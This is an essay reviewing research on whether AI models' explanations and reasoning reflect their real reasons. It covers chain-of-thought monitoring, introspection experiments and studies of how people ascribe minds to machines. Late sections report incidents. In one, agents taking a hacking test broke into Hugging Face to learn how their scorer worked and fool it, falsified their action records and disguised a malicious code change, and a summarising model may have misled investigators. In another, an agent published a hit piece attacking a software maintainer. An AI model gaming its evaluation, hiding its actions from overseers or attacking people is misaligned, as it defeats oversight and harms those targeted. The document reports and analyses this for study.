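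METR illustrates what it counted as informative reasoning with an invented clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning is informative because it shows every step, even though the model lied about where the sum came from. METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without written reasoning. In only three did a model plausibly fail both to show its steps and to mention the clue. OpenAI's model o3, which saw the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases in which a model had used one. It wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the others.

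METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this may have made them more open about using them. But the result suggests that the reasoning a model has to write out to reach its answer is better evidence of its reasons than its reply to "Why?". A teacher can often tell from a pupil's rough work that he copied, whatever he says when she asks him. If the reunion agent had to write out its comparison of caterers in order to choose one, its user could check that comparison for the booking on Saturday.

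Monitoring a model's reasoning text only works while the model writes down the reasoning it needs in a form that others can follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that monitoring the reasoning text of its newest model had become less reliable.

### Carrying the one

In the hint experiments, researchers infer what influenced a model by checking whether its answers change. The Anthropic researchers who found the planned rhymes looked inside the network instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum at about 92. Another part used only the 6 and the 9 to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together these produced 95.

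When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school.

The model need not have been lying. It learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, while training adjusted its connections until its own sums came out right. Nothing in that process required the explanation to match the calculation. The explanation also justifies the answer, since anyone who carries the 1 can confirm that it is 95. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know how the model works, for example to predict whether it would make mistakes with longer numbers.

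### "Did you mean to say that?"

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for cases in which a model's account of itself does depend on its internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment that resembles Johansson's trick with the photographs. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 typically said, correctly, that it was an accident.

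Lindsey then reran the conversation, but changed the network's activity. He had made a pattern that stood for bread by recording the activity just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting its average activity for a hundred other words. He added this pattern while the model was processing the sentence about the painting, before the word "bread" appeared in its reply. This time the model replied that it had meant the word, and made up an explanation of why. In one case it then backed away from its explanation as too strange.

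The text was the same both times, so the model must have based its answer partly on some trace of the network's activity before the reply, not only on rereading the conversation. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran two controls. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, so interfering with the network was not enough to cause it. Adding the bread pattern after the reply, when he asked his question, did not work either. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine Claude models he compared, and it appeared only when he intervened slightly more than halfway through the network's layers.

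The model may have remembered what it had intended, since the pattern came from a moment when it was about to talk about bread. But the pattern might also have made bread seem relevant to the painting, so that the word no longer looked out of place. Lindsey suggests a fairly simple mechanism that checks whether a word agrees with what the network had been predicting. For the assistant, predicting its own next word is close to intending to say it, though the prediction may still be only a leaning, as "rabbit" was before the line about the carrot took shape.

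The unmanipulated model did better than most of Johansson's participants, who accepted a choice they had not made. But the comparison favors the model, because "bread" is a much cruder substitution than one woman's face for another. After Lindsey planted the pattern, the model behaved like the participant in the earrings example and explained a choice it had not made.

In a related experiment, Lindsey told models that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. To count as a success, it had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In one of the odder failures, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that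 the ocean remained calm.

### What the models may be noticing

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found something similar in Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer for it with "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone else had written the start of its answer, and it usually answered yes. A language model stores a record of how it processed each earlier token and uses that record as it writes. The experimenters replaced the record of the question with one from another conversation, in which the user had asked the model to describe haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the model now answered no.

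Across five topics, the swap cut the probability that the model would report interference from between 56 and 99 per cent to below 1 per cent, except for chemical elements, where it fell to 16 per cent. The opposite swap could make the model deny choosing an answer it had chosen freely. Both swaps could work even after the answer was complete, which suggests that the model compares the question's record with the answer only when it has to judge whether the answer was its own.

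G. and Lindsey call the record they replaced a stored intent. But the new record came from a request to describe haggis, so it also contained a different question. The model may have concluded only that the user had asked about haggis, which would be a mistaken belief about the conversation and need not involve any memory of a plan. A better test would change the planned food but leave the record of the question alone, and the injection of "bread" comes closer to this.

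Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a different explanation of why models report injected thoughts. A model might notice only that something is unusual, and nothing about its own states. They added trials in which they injected nothing and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two of the models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often reported these trials as injections too. When the experimenters allowed "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

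This counts against the claim that the models detect tampering with their networks, but less against the claim that they know something of what is going on in them. Someone with a tune stuck in her head may not know whether she heard it on the radio or thought of it herself, but she knows it is there. Singh and colleagues grant that a system could monitor its states without knowing where they came from. Their explanation also fits the bread experiment poorly, because injecting an unrelated word is just as unusual but did not lead the model to accept "bread" as its own. When G. and Lindsey isolated the internal signals that track how surprising a word is, changing only those signals did not change Llama's verdict.

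Other attempts to repeat the injection experiment have had mixed results. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran it on open-weight models and found that the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They still found some evidence of introspection that their controls could not explain. However, they argue that the models detect that something has happened without detecting what it was. If so, a model that names the concept correctly may be guessing from what the injection makes it inclined to say. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reports that models can detect concepts injected earlier.

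*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the route inside a network from an injected concept to the model's report of it. By default, some late parts of the network push the answer towards "No". The injected concept activates earlier parts, which suppress that push. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an injection just makes a model say yes to everything. But the route might only detect injections, which never happen in ordinary conversation, and play no part in how a model explains its advice about a loan.

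### What an outsider could work out

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could explain their choices no better than a stranger could. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and colleagues use this comparison with an outsider to test for introspection. They say that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its own states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They apply the test to models that report their own temperature, the setting that makes their choice of tokens more or less random. A model may correctly infer that its temperature is high because its last paragraph was wild, but this doesn't count as introspection, since anyone who read the paragraph could infer the same thing.

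A model may seem to pass this test without having access to its own states. Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal activity, and showed that the model could learn from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier that was given only the words of the sentences, before the model had processed them, and it predicted the group at least as well as the model did. When they sorted the sentences in a way unrelated to meaning, the model did little better than it would have by always naming the larger group.

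Dillon Plunkett and colleagues produced better evidence of self-knowledge in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options, such as flats, by comparing weighted sums of their features. Common sense would be a poor guide to the weights, because they were random. A model might learn to give ceiling height a lot of weight and the view almost none. The models could still report their weights with some accuracy without seeing their earlier choices, and further training on such reports made them more accurate.

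Nisbett and Wilson's explanation for people's answers does not work here, because the weights were random and no general theory of what buyers like would reveal them. An outsider could estimate the weights from a long series of choices, but that takes more work than asking. Plunkett and colleagues recognise that the result does not show whether the model observes itself as it decides. In training, it may have learned that ceiling height matters to its choices at the same time as it learned to prefer high ceilings. People also have this kind of knowledge. A man may know that he is mean with money and correctly give that as his reason for refusing someone a loan, without having observed himself making the decision.

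Singh and colleagues are interested in a strong sense of introspection, which requires a system to have states about its other states, not just an advantage over outsiders. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. Its reports would be reliable, but it would not be thinking about itself any more than a smoke alarm does. Lindsey also requires such higher-order states and says that he has only indirect evidence of them.

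This demand may be stricter than someone who asks "Why?" needs. The woman with the loan wants to know whether the risk of expensive borrowing led to the advice. The chatbot's explanation would be good enough for her if it would have been different had something else led to the advice, and if it were more reliable than her own guess. The experiments show that models can sometimes meet this standard for simple facts about themselves, such as a trained preference or a single word. None of them shows that a chatbot can meet it for advice that depends on many considerations. Finding out would require knowing which of its internal states a model can put into words, a question that Gurnee and colleagues took up in July 2026.

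In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that even perfectly reliable reports would not make a chatbot a participant in giving and asking for reasons. Following Brandom, he holds that a speaker's commitments depend on its position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction it. He concludes that observing a speaker's behaviour could never establish that it has such a position, but leaves open whether future institutions might give one to a machine. He is right that a reliable report is not yet a commitment, since a fuel gauge can be reliable without committing itself to anything. But people do consider behaviour when they grant such positions. If a colleague's explanations never affected what he did next, the others would eventually stop asking him for them.

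## Experiments on how people treat machines that talk

Suppose the woman with the car loan says of the chatbot, "It thinks I should keep my savings." She may be speaking out of habit, as people do when they say a car doesn't want to start. She may have found that treating the chatbot as a cautious adviser helps her predict what it will say about her mortgage. Or she may believe that someone has considered her case and holds a view on it. Experimenters need evidence beyond her remark to tell which explanation is right.

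### ELIZA and the secretary

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, and in one version it played a psychotherapist. Bonard, in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, explains how it produced its replies. When a user typed the word "mother", the program gave a stock reply such as "Tell me more about your family". It repeated other statements back with "my" changed to "your" and "me" to "you". If it found no keyword, it returned to something the user had typed earlier. The role of therapist hid the program's lack of knowledge, since a therapist who says "Tell me more about boats" doesn't seem ignorant of boats.

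Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But people also want privacy when they write in a diary, without thinking that the diary is listening. The secretary may have believed that someone was there, or she may just not have wanted her employer to read what she typed.

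### Explaining what a robot did

Grammar encourages people to talk about machines as if they had minds. Freire and colleagues note that the verb "says" in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" already presents ChatGPT as a speaker. Such wording is therefore weak evidence of what people believe about machines.

In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (2019), Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle compared how people explain the behaviour of humans and robots. People used the same kinds of explanation for both, including reasons that mention what the agent believed or wanted, but at somewhat different rates. The study does not show whether people mean these explanations literally, because someone who says that a robot "wanted" to reach the door may have no other short way to put it.

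In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed participants pictures of a humanoid robot in various scenes, each with two descriptions, one in terms of the robot's mind and one in terms of its mechanism. Participants moved a slider towards the description they found more fitting. On average they leaned towards the mechanical one, but for some scenes they favoured the mental one. Showing participants both wordings reduces the influence of habits of speech. The method still does not show whether they believe the robot has a mind, since they may prefer the mental description only because it makes the robot's next move easier to guess.

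Markus Kneer's *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) comes closer to testing whether people hold machines to account. Kneer found that participants ascribed an intention to deceive to a robot, called its deceptive statement a lie as readily as a human's, and blamed it as much. Blame goes beyond prediction and belongs to what Strawson called the participant attitude. But the participants were judging a robot in a story, and readers can also blame a fictional character, such as the fox in a fable, without any consequences for themselves.

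### The same bad offer from a person and a computer

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything, so a player who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey and colleagues, 2003) tested whether people respond differently when the same offer comes from a computer rather than a person.

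They introduced each of 19 participants to ten people and said that these would be the partners. Each participant then lay in a brain scanner and played one round with each partner, mixed with ten rounds against a computer. In fact the experimenters had fixed all the offers in advance, and the two sets were identical. Participants accepted every even split. They refused the worst offers significantly more often when these came from a person. The significance tests that Sanfey and colleagues report fit the following counts, with two offers of each size to each participant:

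| Offer out of $10 | Refused from a person | Refused from the computer |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 18 of 38 (47%) | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| $1 | 23 of 38 (61%) | 13 of 38 (34%) |

The anterior insula, a brain region associated with anger and disgust, was more active when an unfair offer came from a person than from a computer.

The difference is large for so small an experiment, though the tests seem to count a participant's two refusals as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Participants also gave up money, so the difference is more than a habit of speech. But they may have refused a person's offer because they resented the greed behind it, or because they disliked seeing somebody else keep $8, which a computer can't do. Sally Blount had already separated these motives in 1995. In one version of her game, another person stood to receive the rest of the money, but chance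 determined the split. People were willing to accept less than when that person had chosen the split, so it matters to them whether someone meant to offer so little.

The refusals of the computer's offers are harder to explain, because a participant who turned down $1 from a machine gained nothing and punished nobody. Some may have felt that the computer was treating them unfairly. But the rounds came in random order, so others may have refused all bad splits without thinking about who had made them. An experimenter could test this by having one group play only against the computer and then asking them what they thought they had achieved by refusing.

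### Guessing the next move

Gallagher, Jack and colleagues (2002), in *Imaging the Intentional Stance in a Competitive Game*, scanned volunteers' brains while they played stone, paper, scissors. The volunteers believed they were playing the experimenter in some rounds and a computer in others, but during the scans the opponent's moves were always a random sequence. Only one region, at the front of the brain near the midline, was more active when volunteers thought they were playing the experimenter. This region had also been active in earlier experiments where people thought about other people's minds.

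The result does not show whether the volunteers were responding to their opponent being human or to their opponent having a strategy. Abu-Akel, Apperly and colleagues (2020), in *Re-imaging the intentional stance*, point out that experiments of this kind usually compare a person who is trying to win with a computer that follows simple rules, so the two differences occur together. They therefore told 24 students to expect four opponents: a professional player, a person who followed a script, an artificial intelligence that analysed their strategy, and a computer that followed a script. All four were the same program choosing at random, and no student reported afterwards having doubted who the opponents were.

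Much of the brain network that people use to think about other minds was more active when students believed that their opponent was thinking, for both the person and the artificial intelligence. Believing that the opponent was human made a further difference in only two parts of the network. Abu-Akel and colleagues suggest that people spontaneously start thinking about a human opponent's mind, even when he is following a script and his thoughts can't affect the game.

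This design separates predicting an opponent from responding to a person better than the earlier one did. A student who wants to beat the artificial intelligence has good reason to ask what it expects her to do next, whether or not she believes anyone is there. The extra response to the scripted person has no such use. Still, activity in these regions is only indirect evidence of what students believed about their opponents, because a region that is active when people think about minds may also be active for other reasons.

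Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues (2026), in *Task-dependent increases and decreases of BOLD signal in theory of mind*, analysed players' moves as well as their brain activity. The 46 participants thought they were playing against one of the experimenters. They repeated their previous gesture only 27 per cent of the time, and 26 per cent after a win, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random. Zheltyakova and colleagues take this as a sign that participants expected their opponent to notice a successful pattern and counter it. This may be only part of the explanation, because people also avoid repetition when they try to make up a random sequence without an opponent. The experiment had no machine opponent. In the control task, participants pressed a button for a shape they had been told to pick, so they didn't have to guess what anyone else would do.

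A machine's manner can also affect the mental states people attribute to it. In *Beyond human-likeness*, participants played the game against a person, a humanoid robot, a robot with a forklift, and a computer. They watched videos in which the person and the robots celebrated winning and showed exasperation at losing, while the computer showed only a screensaver. According to the paper's full title, "socialness is more influential" than looking human when people attribute mental states to robots. The forklift robot, for example, had expressive eyes made of pixels, while the humanoid had only two lights.

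In experiments like that of Abu-Akel and colleagues, the opponent has to behave the same way whatever participants believe about it, so the experiments can't show that participants are right to look for a strategy. A student who tried to work out what the artificial intelligence was planning was trying to understand a random sequence. Her response would have been good evidence of how she saw the opponent, but not that it planned anything.

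### One message with two labels

Prediction matters less when people only have to say how a message they have received makes them feel. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Matan Rubin and colleagues, reports nine experiments of this kind, with 6,282 participants in all. Participants described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. A language model wrote every reply, but the experimenters told some participants that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who suspected that the supposed human author had used AI also gave lower ratings.

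In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak varied both the true author of a message and the author named on its label. Messages written by an AI made people feel more heard than messages written by other people, but people felt less heard when they believed a message came from an AI. The wording and the believed author therefore had separate effects.

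Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to isolating the belief that someone is there, because a habit of responding warmly to warm words would have produced the same ratings under both labels. But readers can also infer effort from the label, since a person gives up some of her time to write a kind reply and an AI can write thousands. They may value that effort in itself, as someone may value a handwritten letter of condolence above a printed card. Experimenters could test this by comparing a reply that a person wrote in a few seconds with one that took her half an hour.

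The label's effect on ratings also doesn't show whether readers are right. A language model wrote every reply in Rubin's experiments, so readers who felt that another human cared about them were mistaken about who had written to them. Those who saw the AI label knew that a model had written the reply, but their lower ratings don't show that it lacked any concern for them.

### The minds people ascribe to ChatGPT

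Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, surveyed 410 adults in the United States in the summer of 2024. Participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100. Although 57 per cent chose a number above 1, half of the participants chose 6 or less, so it would be misleading to report that most Americans think ChatGPT is conscious. When Colombatto and Fleming asked the same question in July 2023, 67 per cent chose a number above 1, and the average was 25.6, compared with 21.5 a year later. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that the two samples differed, and do not conclude that opinion had changed.

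Participants also rated 20 more specific mental capacities, which fell into two groups. Capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, choosing, deciding and reasoning, received an average rating of 59, while those related to experience, such as fear, guilt and resentment, averaged 12. Many people therefore seem willing to credit ChatGPT with the kind of planning that Bratman associated with intentions, but not with the feelings they expect of someone who has let them down. But the higher ratings may reflect only a habit of speech. A driver who says her satnav has planned a route might give it a similar score for planning.

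Some phrases make readers more likely to think a chatbot is conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which displays of self-reflection and emotion affected ratings of consciousness more than apparent knowledge did, though the same cue could raise one person's rating and lower another's. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such a cue. Developers can train a chatbot to write this more often, so ratings could rise without the chatbot getting better at telling when it is wrong. People with technical knowledge can be persuaded too. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient, partly because it could discuss emotions and seemed aware of itself.

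The relation between using chatbots and ascribing minds to them is also unclear. In the 2023 survey, people who used chatbots more ascribed more consciousness to them. In 2024 the ratings rose with the use of companion apps such as Replika, but not with the use of ordinary chatbots. Companion apps may persuade their users that someone is there, or people who are inclined to think so may be more likely to seek them out. A survey at one point in time can't settle this. Colombatto and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which seeing as few as three of ChatGPT's answers raised people's estimates of its mental capacities.

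### Trusting it and taking its advice

The 410 participants also answered 40 questions such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could change their own. This advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only 62 per cent of the time. When it conflicted with their answer, participants switched in 58 per cent of cases.

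Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched to its advice more often, while those who ascribed more experience to it switched slightly less. Participants who rated it as more conscious tended to say they trusted it more in general, with a correlation of 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the correlation between consciousness ratings and how often participants took its advice was −0.10, and the statistical analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relation.

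This is a useful check on questionnaires, because someone who says she trusts a chatbot but doesn't follow its advice may be expressing a general liking for it. People seem to use their judgments of intelligence more for prediction, since those who think ChatGPT knows geography have a reason to expect it to be right about Colombia. But the experiment does not show that the intelligence ratings caused the switching. It also used factual questions, where an adviser's goodwill hardly matters. A user who asks whether to leave her husband may care much more whether the adviser can feel anything, and Colombatto and colleagues expect that emotion could matter more in advice about relationships.

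### What interrogators relied on

In the standard Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 five-minute games with 284 students and online workers. Some models received only some background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also told to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, seldom wrote more than five words and never ended a sentence with a full stop.

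| Machine | How often interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 as the 19-year-old | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B as the 19-year-old | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

GPT-4.5 in character therefore seemed more human than the people it competed with. Newer work suggests that this does not depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in Finnish, in which judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The experimenters had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. With so few games, however, the experiment could have missed a modest ability among the judges to tell the machine from the person.

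Interrogators in the American games mostly made small talk (61 per cent of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (half of games). Only 12 per cent of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators did best when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or tried to make the machine ignore its instructions. Afterwards they most often justified their verdicts by the witness's style of writing, such as a typing error, or by how the conversation had flowed. They were more often right when they cited a witness's ignorance of something any AI should know. Some could say only that their verdict felt right. Even those who gave clear explanations may have been wrong about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were.

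Some of the interrogators behind ELIZA's 23 per cent chose it because they thought no AI would be so rude or sarcastic. They had to pick one of the two as human, and ELIZA did not match their idea of a modern chatbot. Their choice was based on what they believed about machines and had little to do with feeling understood. Other interrogators may well have been gullible or inattentive, but the 23 per cent does not prove that people still see a mind in very simple tricks.

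The Turing test measures a belief that someone is there, since the interrogator has to identify one of the witnesses as a person. But it can't show whether a machine has reasons for what it writes. The interrogators who took GPT-4.5 for a human being were wrong whether or not it had reasons, and those who recognised it as a machine did not thereby show that it had none.

An experiment could help distinguish the three possibilities by telling people halfway through a conversation that their partner is a machine, while keeping its style and abilities the same. Someone with only a habit of speech would presumably go on saying "it thinks". Someone who imagined a mind in order to predict its answers could continue as long as the predictions were still good. Someone who had believed that a person was there might stop apologising for slow replies or being hurt by careless ones. She might also go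 on asking "Why did you say that?", and the experimenter could then let her choose between the chatbot's own explanation and an engineer's more accurate one. If she wanted only to predict what it would write next, she should prefer the engineer's.

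## Reports from use by investigators, maintainers and moderators

Outside the laboratory, people who want to know why a machine did something can seldom choose between its explanation and an engineer's. They have to ask whoever is still available, which sometimes doesn't include the machine.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report on six days they spent at OpenAI on METR's behalf, partly to find out what the agents' reasoning had been. They could not question the agents, because about 95 per cent had run on an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated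 after the incident. Instead, they questioned OpenAI's staff and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another on an improvised message board.

An agent in ExploitGym has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out how to produce the flag without doing the task, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had done this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal solutions.

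The best evidence for this is that the agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI did not check transcripts in this way, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flag. Someone who knew how the test worked, and assumed only that the agents wanted to pass, would have expected them to do that and stop. They carried on for days, and to explain why, we have to mention what they believed about the scoring. In the same way, we explain why a man waits for an hour at a disused bus stop by saying he thinks a bus is coming.

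Many agents were also confident that their task was impossible, so a stolen solution would have been no use to them. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. This fits the behavioural test of intention by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent should drop a means that no longer serves its end. But the transcript stops shortly afterwards, so the agent may just have run out of time.

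The experiments with planted hints showed that reasoning text can omit what influenced a model. These agents, however, wrote down much that they had reason to hide. Some tried to falsify the record of their actions and planned this openly in their chains of thought, apparently assuming that the scorer would not read them.

To find out how common each motive was, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, go through the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It could record several reasons for the same agent:

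| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When it had to choose a primary motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are much less certain than the general conclusion, because Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them carefully and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent looking for records of other attempts might want to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had judged those attempts.

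GPT-5.6 Sol was also poorly suited to judging the agents in the attack, because about 5 per cent of them had run on it. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had passed off a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had Sol review the case again, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose.

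Even a motive that predicts what agents do may be the investigator's description rather than the agents' own reason. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for some hours quickly joined the attack. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent that wanted to learn about the scorer would have joined, but so would one that copied the majority and repeated their purpose as its own. Both would mention the scorer in their reasoning, so both would count towards the 97.

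An experimenter could test whether the agents cared about the scorer or followed the crowd by running them again and telling them that nobody would read their transcripts. Agents that cared about the scorer should then hand in the flag and leave, while those that followed the crowd should stay as long as the others did. Case reports can suggest such experiments, and they record conduct that nobody would have thought to test for. But the incident happened only once, and the investigators could not rerun it with one circumstance changed.

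### Promises and objections among agents

Unlike the poetry discussion that Roth and Lien arranged, the message board is also a case of programs communicating at length without a person in between. The agents asked one another for help, objected to one another's plans and sometimes gave way. One agent was considering emailing a stranger to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email, saying it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. The first agent then dropped the idea. If a colleague did this, we would say he had listened to an objection. However, the agent that objected probably took part in the attack, so any scruples it had were selective.

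Another agent had promised to try a risky experiment that would help the others but probably ruin its own chances. It later tried to put this off for two hours. When a third agent urged it to keep its word, it reasoned that going ahead was fair and decided to keep the promise, though Wijk and colleagues are not certain that it ran the experiment. This looks like commitment, which Williams found weakest in the planned rhymes, because the agent treated its earlier promise as a reason to act against what it would otherwise have preferred. But the third agent had also told it that it had nothing to lose, since it had already seen the flag and the scorer would fail it anyway. If it did go ahead, the reason could have been either the promise or the belief that it had nothing to lose.

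One of OpenAI's researchers pointed out that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they did what other agents asked. This does not rule out a motive, since a child whose parents trained her to share may later share because she wants her friend to have something. But some agents called their own behaviour "altruistic", and that description alone is not enough evidence that it was.

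After one of the agents accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing important messages with cryptographic keys so that others could check that the same agent was still speaking. At least 19 agents published such keys, which can help others verify which agent made a promise but can't ensure that the agent keeps it.

### The maintainer and MJ Rathbun

Scott Shambaugh had no transcripts to read when an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun attacked him in a blog post in February 2026. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, and decides which changes to its code to accept. The agent had proposed a small improvement. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to newcomers. Shambaugh closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who understands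 each change to be involved. The agent then published the post.

In its post, the agent claimed to know Shambaugh's real motives. He recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it called him insecure, said he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, and accused him of protecting his "little fiefdom". It treated a policy he could explain and defend as a symptom of his psychology. A doctor does the same when he hears only a symptom in a patient's complaint, but here a machine did it to a person.

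Shambaugh directed his "Why?" at the person who had deployed the agent, whose identity he did not know. He said he was not upset and asked them to get in touch, because he wanted to know which model the agent ran on and what was in its "soul document", the file that sets the personality of an agent built with OpenClaw, the free software behind MJ Rathbun. An engineer would ask similar questions about a fault. He also replied to the agent, but mostly for other agents that might later read the page and learn how to behave. This was close to what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which includes training and managing. But Shambaugh also wrote that the agent had tried to bully its way into the software, and people usually respond to bullying with resentment.

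Some people said that such agents only play characters. Shambaugh replied that if a man breaks into your house, it doesn't matter whether he is a career criminal or just trying out the lifestyle. The damage is the same either way, but the comparison doesn't show whether the agent is to blame, because both burglars are people who decided to break in, and whether the agent decided anything is disputed.

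MJ Rathbun apologised, both in the discussion of its code and in a further post. One of Shambaugh's readers took this as a conscious being accepting responsibility after an emotional outburst. Another thought the original attack was a stock denunciation with Shambaugh's details filled in. The apology could be formulaic too, since public apologies after online quarrels are just as familiar a form of writing. The agent's behaviour after the apology might have helped to decide between these readings, but it said in a later comment that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers. If it attacked nobody else, either the instruction or remorse could explain why.

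### What came out about the operator

Shambaugh investigated whether a person had been directing the agent. Its public activity ran for 59 hours without a real break, at regular intervals day and night, and the attack appeared eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent had been working on its own. The pattern is good evidence that nobody was typing the whole time, but an operator could have ordered the attack in one sentence and left the agent to carry it out. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) therefore objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

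The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software. The blogger Jonas writes that the instructions the operator disclosed gave the agent aggressive traits but did not tell it to do harm. If so, the operator made the attack on Shambaugh more likely without choosing it. That would be a plausible answer to Shambaugh's question, but it rests largely on the word of an anonymous person with an obvious interest in denying that he ordered the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator also deleted the machine the agent ran on, so nobody can check his account against what was stored there.

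The operator had switched the agent between several models from different companies, so the model that wrote the apology may not have been the one that wrote the attack. Only a name, a set of accounts and some files lasted from one to the other. Someone who wanted to accept the apology would have to treat these together as the wrongdoer.

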